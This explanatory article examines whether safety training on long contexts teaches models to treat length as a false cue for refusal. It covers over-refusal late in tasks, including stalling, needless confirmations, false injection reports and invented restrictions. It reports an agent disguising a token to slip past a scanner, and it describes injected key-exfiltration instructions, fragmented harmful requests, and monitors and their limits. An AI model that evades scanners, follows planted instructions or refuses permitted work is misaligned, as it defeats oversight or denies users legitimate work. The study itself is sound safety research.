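# Context length as a false cue for refusal after safety training on long contexts

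## Long tasks and the safety training aimed at them

Length-targeted safety training trains language models on examples that place hazards in long contexts or late turns. It aims to make a model behave as safely at the end of a long conversation or automated task as it does in a short exchange. This matters because many models that decline a harmful request in a short chat will comply when a similar request reaches them through a long document or a long chain of actions. However, a model may also learn from this training that length is a sign of danger, and then refuse legitimate work or treat it as suspicious late in a task.

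### Tokens, turns and trajectories

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the tokens available to it when it produces its next output, and the context length is the number of those tokens. In a chat, the context grows with each turn because the user's messages and the model's replies stay in it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read files, run commands, search the web or send messages. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. Software formats the record so far into the model's input, the model writes an output, the software interprets that output as an action, and the result is added to the record before the next step. Text that a tool returns, such as a file, a web page or a log, is called tool output. The trajectory is the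 full record of one task, with user messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool outputs in order. A single log file can add thousands of tokens, so an agent's context often grows much faster than a chat's.

A hazard is something in the trajectory that makes the next action wrong to take. It may be a harmful request from the user, made openly or in pieces. It may also be a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has planted in tool output to divert the model from its user's task.

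### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal means declining a request or, for an agent, withholding an action. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may write a refusal and still issue the forbidden tool call, so anyone who checks an agent's safety has to look at what it did as well as what it wrote. Over-refusal means refusing, stalling or restricting a task that the applicable rules permit. In typical cases described in *AgentBoundary* (2026), a work on tool-using agents, the agent stops before a change it has authority to make, mistakes synthetic data for something harmful, or gives general safety advice instead of doing the work.

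After a model's main training on large amounts of text, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine which outputs are probable. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, then train the model to make those responses more probable. For agents, each pair can cover a whole task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an earlier method, AgentAlign, that combines refusals of harmful tasks with examples of harmless tasks carried out in multiple steps using tools. *AgentBoundary* works on single steps of an agent's written reasoning. Its training examples leave safe and useful steps unchanged and make small corrections to steps that are unsafe or refuse unnecessarily.

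In preference training, the developer supplies two outputs for the same input and marks one as better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. *TRACE* (2026) trains on preference pairs for single requests and then tests on attacks that unfold over many turns. This approach assumes that refusal learned from short examples will carry over to long ones, whereas length-targeted training assumes that the model needs to be trained on long examples.

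In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Beyond Task Completion* cites a method that trains agents this way in isolated test environments, where they learn to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the reward comes from a language model that picks the safer of two trajectories for the same task. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer, which helps them follow its safety policies.

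All these methods base the training signal on what the model did. If a refusal scores well, training strengthens it whether the model was responding to the harmful request or to something else the dangerous examples shared. Over-refusal is a familiar result, and *TRACE* lists it with lost general capability among the common drawbacks of safety fine-tuning. Trained refusals are only one part of a deployed system. OpenAI combines them with separate classifiers and after-the-fact detection.

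### Why developers target long contexts

Most safety tests of the early 2020s consisted of a single short request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good results on them carry over to long inputs, using a benchmark of 1,543 cases. (Mianqiu Huang and colleagues gave the same name to a separate training set.) Crowd workers collected web documents, averaging 5,424 words, on sensitive subjects such as money laundering and self-harm, and wrote three instructions for each that might draw out an unsafe answer. The researchers kept the instruction most likely to do so. Each model answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once after it, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe.

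Of 16 models, mostly from 2024, 14 scored below 55%. The other two were Claude 3.5 Haiku at 77.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.8%. A small Mistral model scored lowest, at 12.3%. Every model did better when given the instruction without the document. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 74.2% on the instructions alone and 13.4% with the document.

That comparison is uneven because a long case gives the model two chances to fail and a short case only one. If the two answers failed independently, the scoring rule alone would lower Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 89.9% on short cases to about 81% on long ones, which is most of the way to its actual long score. The same calculation gives about 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored 13.4% on long cases. So the decline is real for the weaker models but may be small for the strongest one.

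Lu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. They cut the documents in 200 of the longest cases to various lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs each time. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then hardly changed, which suggests that the relevant material affected them much more than the amount of text did. A second test, on 400 cases, also suggests that content matters. All four models were least safe with the original document, and safer when the researchers replaced it with unrelated text or random words of the same length.

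In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from the difficulty of working out what a request amounts to. They took 100 harmful requests from the existing AdvBench collection. In the control condition, the request appeared word for word in the context. In the other conditions, they split it into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. "Single-hop" cases had two complementary fragments, "chain" cases had three that built on one another, and "multi-hop" cases had four, from which the model first had to infer a missing link. Every input ended with the same neutral question, which asked the model to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. They tested fifteen models on each version, first alone and then scattered through 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from old books, for 1,200 inputs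 in all. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses.

| How the harmful aim appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Single-hop | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Chain | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Multi-hop | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Having to infer the aim lowers safety more than added length does. Averaged over the three fragmented conditions, it lowers safety by 45 points, to 55%, with no added text. Safety then falls to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Not every model got worse with length. On multi-hop cases, GPT-oss-120b fell from 93% to 37%, while Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking rose from 29% to 64%.

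Some of that rise may come from the scoring. An automated judge rated each response from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled the harmful aim, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe. A muddled or incomplete answer therefore counts as safe even if the model did not refuse. Confusion does not explain the unsafe responses, however. When the researchers built harmless aims in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed every multi-hop one at 64,000 tokens, so it could evidently work out the aim. On the harmful counterparts, it was safe in only 40% of cases.

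In the same study, Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned variants of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On the fragmented requests, safety rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with SafePATH and to 55.0% with STAR-1. On XSTest, a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1. Neither result concerns length, but together they are early evidence that safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

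The number of turns matters for agents as well as the number of tokens. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe completions rise as tool-using agents get more turns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that grants access. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole string never appeared in what the scanner checked. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused access to the model.

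OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It reports that training for this capability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, but does not describe the training. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI says the first version of these safeguards was "deliberately conservative" and that it has since tuned them to interrupt less. This shows that OpenAI noticed the system as a whole was stopping long work too readily, but not whether the model itself refuses too often. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, credited new training techniques with stronger resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat refusal training), "including across longer trajectories".

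### What a length-targeted training example looks like

Dai and colleagues build each training example from a harmful task, such as deleting everything in a system directory, which they break into requests that look innocent one at a time. One turn might ask for a list of the directories, and a later one for their deletion. They let an agent work through the sequence and cut the trajectory just after the last user message, before the model responds. They throw out any trajectory in which the harm has already happened, because no next action could prevent it. For the rest, they get the correct next action by showing the same model the task with its aim stated openly, because the model tends to behave safely in that case. The finished example pairs the long, innocent-looking trajectory with that safe action, which is typically to stop.

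This method trains an encoder, an added component that condenses the trajectory into a signal for the model, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The pairing would look much the same if the developer trained the model directly. In every hazardous example, the moment to stop comes at the end of a multi-turn record, so Dai and colleagues also train the encoder to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless tasks.

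Other developers mix in harmless material too. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, combines training on refusal templates with turn-aware reinforcement learning. Health and financial advice without refusals makes up 40% of its data. To defend against prompt injections, OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker while aiming to preserve their ability to finish legitimate tasks. Harmless examples like these can teach a model that sensitive subjects are allowed, but whether they also teach it that long tasks are allowed depends on the length of the examples.

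If most of the long examples in safety training are dangerous, then length, heavy tool output and many turns all predict that refusal is the right answer, and a model may learn to rely on these cues. It could then refuse or stall late in legitimate tasks just because they are long.

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to migrate its billing code to a new system, which takes 180 steps. At step 150, the agent reads a file about access keys, the secret strings that let the company's programs log in to one another. In the hazardous version, an attacker has added a line to the file telling the agent to send the keys to an outside address. In the benign version, the file contains a routine instruction to rotate the keys, which means replacing them with new ones, through the approved vault where the company stores its secrets. Company rules allow the rotation, and the migration requires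 it.

With the hazardous file, the agent should leave the keys where they are and report the line to the user, and it may well be able to continue the migration. With the benign file, it should rotate the keys. The 149 steps before the file are identical in the two versions, and the context lengths differ by only a few words. The versions differ in where the keys would go and on whose authority, and a model that has learned to judge by length will miss both differences.

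## What makes context length a spurious cue

A model that refuses at step 150 of a task may be responding to something it read at step 149. To attribute the refusal to length, one has to put the same harmless task in a short context and in a long one, and compare how often the model refuses. With stalling and restriction counted as refusal, the length effect is the difference between two probabilities:

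length effect = P(refuse | task in a long context) − P(refuse | same task in a short context)

If a model refuses 2% of the time on the short version of a task and 12% on the long version, the length effect is 10 percentage points. The text added to make the long version must be harmless and must not change the right action. If it includes a new company rule against rotating keys, for example, the two versions are different tasks, and the difference in refusals can't be attributed to length alone.

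Some of this effect may exist before safety training. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added long stretches of padding (extra text that changes a prompt's length but not its task) to agent tasks. Refusals rose in some models and fell in others, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. To find the part that training added, one also has to measure the same model before the training:

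length-specific excess = length effect after training − length effect before training

Suppose training raises refusals from 1% to 3% on short tasks and from 4% to 15% on long ones. The length effect grows from 3 points to 12, an excess of 9. Subtracting the rise on short tasks (2 points) from the rise on long tasks (11 points) gives the same figure. Training that raised refusals by 10 points at every length would do a lot of damage, but its excess would be zero because the added caution doesn't depend on length. The result also depends on whether the length effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If training doubled both of the original rates, to 2% and 8%, the excess would be 3 points even though the long rate was still four times the short one.

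An experiment on where text appears in a prompt illustrates the subtraction. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice collection, a Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of first questions and 4% of second ones. After training with StruQ, a defence that teaches a model to prioritise instruction fields over data fields, it refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. The gap grew from 3.5 percentage points to 84, so training added 80.5. The exact figure is uncertain because Li and colleagues report the untrained model's refusals by position but also write that it received each question separately. Still, a 90% refusal rate on harmless exam questions would be hard to explain without the training.

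### Four cues that grow together

Long contexts usually have more turns than short ones, as well as more tokens (for an agent, each step counts as a turn), and more of their text comes from tools. The passage that determines whether the next action is right also tends to come later. These four cues increase together in ordinary agent work because most steps add a tool output and the agent usually acts on what it has just read. A model trained on dangerous long tasks could learn to rely on any of the four, or on a mixture.

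Each of them can change while the other three stay the same. The table shows the benign billing migration, in which the agent should rotate the keys, and four variants of it. The figures are invented and describe the context when the agent has to decide about the keys.

| Version | Tokens | Steps | Share of text from tools | Position of the keys file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120,000 | 150 | 75% | End |
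| Wordier | 240,000 | 150 | 75% | End |
| Batched | 120,000 | 15 | 75% | End |
| Pasted | 120,000 | 150 | 25% | End |
| Early | 120,000 | 150 | 75% | Start |

In the wordier variant, the files and the agent's own notes are twice as long. In the batched variant, the agent opens ten files with each call, so it reads the same text in a tenth of the steps. In the pasted variant, the agent asks for most of the source files and an engineer pastes them into the chat. The agent still reads the keys file through a tool, because an instruction from the user carries more authority than one the agent finds in a file. In the early variant, the agent reads the keys file at the first step but still rotates the keys at step 150.

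Rotating the keys is right in all five versions. If a model refuses in the original version but rotates the keys in the batched version, the number of steps is the likely cue. Developers need to know which cue the model uses because balancing one cue in the training data can leave the others as good predictors of refusal.

Hadeliya and colleagues varied the amount, kind and placement of padding separately. In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks fell faster when random padding came after the task description than when the same amount came before it. Among the kinds of padding, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with passages of fiction and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. These scores measure how much of a harmful task the agent completed, not how often it refuses harmless ones. Even so, they show that the effect of a long context depends on more than its token count.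 The researchers inserted the padding as a single block, so they did not test the effect of turn count.

### Why a predictive cue can still be spurious

A spurious cue may predict the label very well in the training data. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of restaurant reviews that tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence does not change whether the writer liked the food. A model that learned the correlation would do badly on reviews by people who prefer sushi. Eisenstein argues that statistics alone cannot identify such cues, since almost every word correlates with the label to some degree. Telling which correlations will fail on other data requires knowledge of the subject.

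Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would remove the label from an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither. The further a feature's probability of sufficiency falls below 1, the more spurious they consider it. Some spurious features are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review. Others, such as the word "not", are necessary but not sufficient. Removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but that meaning also depends on the rest of the sentence.

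In the billing example, length is neither sufficient nor necessary to make an action wrong. Putting 149 harmless steps before a permitted key rotation does not make the rotation forbidden. Removing those steps from the hazardous version leaves the attacker's line in the file, and sending the keys would still be wrong.

Joshi and colleagues want a model's answer to stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, but they point out that even an ideal model has to use a necessary feature. If length is irrelevant to whether a task is hazardous, developers should aim for it to have no effect on refusals. If some hazards depend on length, a small effect might be justified.

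Safety data can teach a model to refuse based on an irrelevant feature. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined VLGuard, a safety training set for models that take both images and text. Only its unsafe queries begin with the word "share". Changing the first word of a harmless question from "What" to "Share" can make a model trained on VLGuard refuse to answer.

### A training set that rewards judging by length

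The mix of examples a developer collects can tie length to refusal in the same way. For example, a training set might contain 10,000 episodes, each pairing a task with the correct response, which is to refuse hazardous tasks and carry out benign ones.

| | Hazardous | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Short | 1,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Total | 4,800 | 5,200 | 10,000 |

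A rule that ignores content, refusing every long task and carrying out every short one, is right in 3,600 + 4,800 = 8,400 episodes, or 84%. Carrying out every task would be right in only 52%. The length rule wrongly refuses 400 benign long tasks and carries out 1,200 hazardous short ones. A model that read the content correctly would avoid both mistakes, so the data don't force it to rely on length. However, length is enough to get most episodes right, and Li and colleagues argue that this kind of training favours cues that are easy to detect.

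The odds of a hazard are 9 to 1 among the long episodes and 1 to 4 among the short ones, a 36-fold difference. The developer created this difference by choosing which episodes to include in the training data, and hazards may be rare at every length in real use. A model that refuses every long task is right nine times in ten on the training episodes. If 1 long task in 1,000 is hazardous in real use, the same model refuses 999 benign tasks for each hazard it stops.

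A developer might try to correct for the rarity of hazards with a formula that Elkan (2001) proved in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It converts a probability that is right at one base rate (the overall share of hazardous cases) into the probability that is right at another, by multiplying the learned odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. The base-rate odds in the training set are 4,800 to 5,200. If 1 task in 1,000 is hazardous in use, whatever its length, the formula lowers the odds that a long task is hazardous from 9 to 1 down to about 1 to 102, which is still nearly ten times the true odds of 1 to 999.

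The remaining error comes from Elkan's assumption that hazardous cases look the same in training and in use, and that benign cases do too. In the invented set, 75% of hazardous episodes are long, compared with about 8% of benign ones, but these proportions may be very different in real traffic. Correcting the base rate fixes the model's estimate of how common hazards are but leaves the learned link between hazards and length intact.

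### Could length be real evidence of danger?

Someone could accept these figures and still argue that length is real evidence of risk, because some attacks need many turns and late actions can have higher stakes. A missed hazard can also do far more harm than a needless refusal, so growing more cautious over a long task might be sensible.

Attackers split harmful work across turns, but even if every attack were long, most long tasks could still be harmless. Length is evidence of a hazard only to the extent that hazardous tasks are long more often than benign ones. If 60% of hazardous tasks and 30% of benign ones are long, learning that a task is long doubles the odds that it is hazardous. If half of all benign tasks are long, learning that a task is long can at most double those odds.

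Length becomes weaker evidence that a task is hazardous as agents take on longer legitimate work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, a coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median was about 45 seconds, so very long stretches were still unusual, and length could have been some evidence of hazard if hazardous tasks often ran that long.

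An attack that needs several turns also does not need a long context. Models often failed to refuse the fragmented requests of Fu and colleagues even with no added text. In the directory-deletion example from Dai and colleagues, the danger comes from what the turns ask for. Replacing them with the same number of harmless turns would remove the danger without changing the length. A model can read what the turns ask for, so it does not need to infer danger from how many there are.

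Long tasks give attackers more places to plant an instruction. If each tool output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a planted instruction, a task with 150 outputs has about a 1 in 670 chance of containing at least one. This is a good reason to check every output, but not to refuse an action when the outputs that led to it look harmless.

Models also miss more in long contexts, so finding nothing wrong in a long record is less reassuring than finding nothing wrong in a short one, but it still lowers the odds of a hazard. Suppose a model never raises a false alarm and its chances of spotting a hazard match the safe-response rates in Fu and colleagues' multi-hop cases, which were 52% with no added text and 40% at 64,000 tokens. When it finds nothing, the odds of a hazard fall to 48% of their starting value in the short context and to 60% in the long one. The long task is riskier than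 the short one, but less risky than it seemed before the model read anything. So if the risk was low enough to accept at the start, weaker reading in long contexts cannot by itself justify a refusal.

### How likely must a hazard be before refusal pays?

The strongest part of the objection is that missing a hazard can do more harm than refusing needlessly. A missed hazard could give an attacker a company's access keys, while a needless refusal might delay an engineer by an hour. It can then be right to refuse a task that is probably harmless. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can reasonably decline a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

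Let C_r be the cost of a needless refusal, C_m the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the next action is hazardous, given everything the model has read. The average cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C_r, because a refusal is needless only if the action is benign. The average cost of going ahead is p × C_m. Refusing is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which gives this rule:

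refuse when p > C_r / (C_r + C_m)

Doctors can use the same reasoning. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a work on evaluating medical tests, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is 1/501, or just under 0.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 999. Evidence that doubles those odds to 2 to 999 raises p to 2/1,001, which is just above the threshold. Refusing is then the better choice even though the task is harmless 99.8% of the time. Under this rule, evidence can justify a refusal if it correlates with hazards in real use, even if it has nothing to do with what makes the action harmful.

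However, refusing at this point gains very little. If a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.998 from refusing and 0.999 from going ahead. The rule also assumes that stopping a hazardous task loses nothing. Elkan criticises a similar assumption in a set of loan data, arguing that turning an applicant down must cost the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Likewise, if an agent abandons the billing migration over a poisoned file, the company loses the migration even though the suspicion was correct. Counting the lost work in both cases raises the threshold from 1/501 to 1/500, and doubling the odds no longer quite reaches it.

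The consequences of approving or refusing also vary from one action to the next. In Elkan's illustrative values for card payments, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. With these values, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. The threshold depends on the size of the payment, not on the number of earlier payments.

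The same reasoning applies to the stakes of late actions, which may often be higher because people tend to build and test software before they deploy it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run software on a shared cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, flagged the commands before they ran. The commands would have been just as destructive in the first minute of the session, and a model can recognise that from the commands themselves.

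A late refusal can also do more harm than an early one, because it may waste more work. If refusing at step 150 is three times as harmful as refusing at the start, the harm ratio falls from 500 to about 167. The evidence would then have to multiply the odds by about six instead of two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to limit this waste. When the check blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm requires only a retry. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the check blocked 0.4% of benign actions. Anthropic notes that even this rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

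### What real traffic would have to look like

Length alone doubles the odds that a task is hazardous only if hazardous tasks are long twice as often as benign ones. A company might handle a million tasks, of which 1,000 are hazardous and 200,000 are long. If hazards are equally common at every length, 200 of them occur in long tasks, and length carries no information about hazard. If 400 of them occur in long tasks, length doubles the odds. That number is plausible, particularly if the company's attackers prefer drawn-out schemes.

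But the company would gain very little by refusing every long task. This policy would prevent 400 misses and cause 199,600 needless refusals. If one miss is as bad as 500 needless refusals, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding only 400 needless refusals. If one miss is as bad as 450, the net harm is equivalent to 19,600 needless refusals. Refusing by length would be clearly worthwhile only if hazards were much more than twice as common in long tasks, or if misses were much more harmful.

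Length would also have to predict hazard after the model had read the content. In Eisenstein's reviews, a reader who has seen the words "crispy and delicious" learns nothing more about the writer's opinion from the word "pizza". In the billing task, the model knows that the new keys will stay in the company's vault and that company rules allow the rotation. Length is useful evidence only if long tasks that look this harmless are hazardous more often than short tasks that look equally harmless. That would have to be true for the agent's particular users and jobs, and remain true as attackers change their methods.

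Anthropic's study of agent use includes 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, but it examines each call in isolation, so it cannot show whether risky actions cluster late in long tasks. A training set cannot show this either. Hazardous tasks are long almost ten times as often as benign ones in the 10,000 invented episodes, but only because the developer chose them that way.

### Asking before an irreversible step

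Instead of refusing or simply going ahead, a suspicious agent can continue with work that is easy to undo and ask the user to confirm before it does anything irreversible. In the billing task, it could show the engineer which keys it is about to replace and where the new ones will go. If its suspicion is wrong, the engineer loses a moment and the migration continues.

The expected loss from asking comes from interrupting the user and from hazards the user approves by mistake. Suppose an interruption is a fiftieth as bad as a needless refusal. At the doubled odds, refusing and going ahead each have an expected loss of about 1. Asking has an expected loss of about 0.12 if the user catches 90% of hazards, and about 0.88 if the user catches only 13.6%.

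The lower catch rate comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than people with their own projects at stake. Even at a 5% catch rate, asking has a slightly lower expected loss than refusing, at about 0.97, but it offers almost no protection.

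Asking less often might help. In its study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 180-step task would need one or two confirmations. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and some may have been simulated. Some evidence also suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject plans for reasons other than danger.

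The testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so an automated check is a useful addition. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic reports that this rate did not change with session length. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not tool outputs or the agent's explanations, which excludes most of the text that makes an agent's context long. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the steady rate covers only how often the check caught dangerous commands. A separate test would have to show whether its false alarm rate is also steady.

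Asking the user to confirm an action does not help when the user is the attacker. Someone who has built up a harmful request over many turns will approve the last step, so the agent has to work out what the turns ask for together and refuse the combined request.

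## Over-refusal late in a task and what resembles it

Late over-refusal doesn't always look like a refusal. In the benign version of the billing migration, the agent reads the instruction to rotate the keys at step 150 and should carry it out. Instead, it might do any of the following:

- Refuse openly, for example by writing that it can't help with changing access keys.
- Abandon the task by summarising the first 149 steps and ending the session, without explaining why it stopped.
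- Ask the engineer to approve a rotation that the engineer has already approved, then ask again before each key.
- Restrict the work with no basis in the rules, for example by rotating the test keys and leaving the live ones alone.
- Treat the file's routine instruction, or a genuine notice from the company that runs the agent, as a prompt injection and report an attack.

Asif and colleagues count an unsupported restriction as over-refusal if it prevents or materially impairs the task. Leaving the live keys alone meets that test, but adding an unrequested line to a log does not. Asking for confirmation is needless when the user has already approved that exact action or could easily undo it.

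False reports of prompt injection are a side effect of a useful defence, and product prompts can reinforce an agent's distrust of instructions. A copy of leaked Claude prompts on Mintlify advises caution with tagged text in a user's message if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values, even if the text claims to come from Anthropic. Claude Code Sourcemap's *System Rules*, a copy of part of the coding agent's prompt, also covers prompt injection. A model that applies such advice too broadly could mistake a genuine notice for a forged one.

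An agent can also stop in response to a false warning. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested three models on 51 pairs of tasks, each with a clean task and a counterpart containing a false warning. A pair counted as over-abstention if the agent completed the clean task but failed the other. Gemini 3 Flash over-abstained in 9.8% of pairs with an ordinary prompt and 86.3% with a prompt that put caution first, although it completed 96% of the clean tasks under both. The researchers ran each task only once per prompt, so the rates are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Only the prompt had changed, so an agent can become far more prone to stopping without further training, and a test on clean tasks may not reveal it.

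### Why a late stop costs more

If the agent refuses at step 5, the engineer loses a few minutes and can give the job to someone else. If it refuses at step 150, the engineer may lose hours of work. The edited files survive, but whoever takes over has to reconstruct what the agent had learned about the code. A new session may also stop at the same place. The company pays for the computing either way. In *Regression*, on Hacker News, a user of Anthropic's managed agents complained of being charged for every session in which an agent read files and then quit without writing code.

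Stopping partway through a migration can leave the system half-changed, which can be worse than losing the work. By step 150, the new billing system might be sending invoices while the old one still records payments. If the agent stops there, the company could bill customers twice until someone works out which changes are complete and finishes or reverses the migration. Reversing it may be impossible if the agent has already deleted the old records.

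This kind of damage depends on where the agent stops and how it refuses, as well as how late it stops. Stopping after the old system is switched off but before the new one is started does more harm than stopping ten steps later, when the new system is running. The engineer at least knows that something is unfinished if the agent refuses openly, but the fault may go unnoticed until customers complain if the agent ends with a summary that doesn't mention the refusal.

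### Other reasons to stop at step 150

Some late refusals are correct, such as refusing to send the keys when the file at step 150 contains the attacker's line. An investigator can delete the line and rerun the task from step 149. If the agent then rotates the keys, the line caused the refusal.

An action late in a task can be unsafe even when the context contains no suspicious text. Asif and colleagues judge each action by the permissions in force when the agent takes it, because an authorisation can expire partway through a task. If the engineer's authority to change keys expired at step 120, the agent is right to refuse a key rotation at step 150 that would have been fine at step 100.

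Other tasks are harmful from the start, and the agent is slow to refuse them. Someone might request a "migration" whose real purpose is to copy customers' card details, and the agent might work on it for 149 steps before stopping, when it should have refused at the start. Models seem more willing to begin harmful work when they have tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of eight models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models acted through tools than in conversation. An agent may later refuse any harmful task it wrongly starts. To identify these cases, an investigator can state the task's whole aim in a sentence or two and check whether the rules permit it.

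An agent may also stop because it has lost track of earlier messages. Suppose the engineer named the approved vault at step 3. By step 150, the model may fail to find that message among 120,000 tokens, call the vault unverified and decline to use it. A simple check is to ask the model to quote the engineer's permission. If it can't, it probably refused because it couldn't find the message. Repeating the permission just before step 150 is a less reliable test, because the reassurance might also overcome a learned suspicion of long tasks.

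However, lost ability does not explain every failure to answer in a long context. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models about an invented reference work on thousands of fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Some questions contained a false statement that the model was supposed to correct, such as a wrong width for a star. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer these questions with 2,000 tokens of the work in its context, but it declined 70% of them at 64,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. At 64,000 tokens, it still answered at least 98% of direct questions about the facts correctly. Correcting a false statement may be harder than recalling a fact, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, the result suggests that a model can become much less willing to answer harmless questions while it can still find the facts.

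Declining to answer for lack of evidence is called abstention, and developers often encourage it so that models don't invent facts. In the ICML paper *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts into Balzac's fiction and gave four models 30 questions about each text, with and without an instruction to answer "not mentioned" instead of making something up. When GPT-5-mini's context was full, at 272,000 tokens, the instruction lowered its accuracy on facts stated in the text from 89% to 72%. Averaged over all context lengths, its accuracy fell only from 96% to 90%. The other three models lost at most two percentage points with a full context.

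The grader gave no credit for either wrong or missing answers, so these scores don't show how many of GPT-5-mini's failures were abstentions. The model also made up fewer answers to questions the text did not cover, as would be expected if it abstained more often. If abstention explains the scores, a prompt about evidence can make a model decline more often in long contexts even when there is no hazard. In the billing task, an instruction never to act on unverified information might have this effect, and an investigator could test this by removing the instruction and rerunning the step.

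Tool output can affect abstention more than the prompt does. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search results could not answer. When the search tool declined to answer, three of the agents abstained 84% of the time on average, up from 24%. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead raised the figure only to 32%. The tool's refusal had little effect on three other agents. So when an agent stops at step 150, it is worth reading the last few tool outputs before attributing the stop to context length.

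The agent's explanation can mislead an investigator. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, made business tools return empty or malformed data to four older models that were handling routine requests. With a neutral prompt, 1 of 396 usable responses cited an invented restriction, such as a nonexistent policy. When Singh added standard wording about privacy and data security to the prompt, 15 of 380 did. Most of these responses concerned medical records. If the company's vault returned nothing at step 150, an agent might similarly tell the engineer that security policy forbids the rotation, when the real problem is a broken connection.

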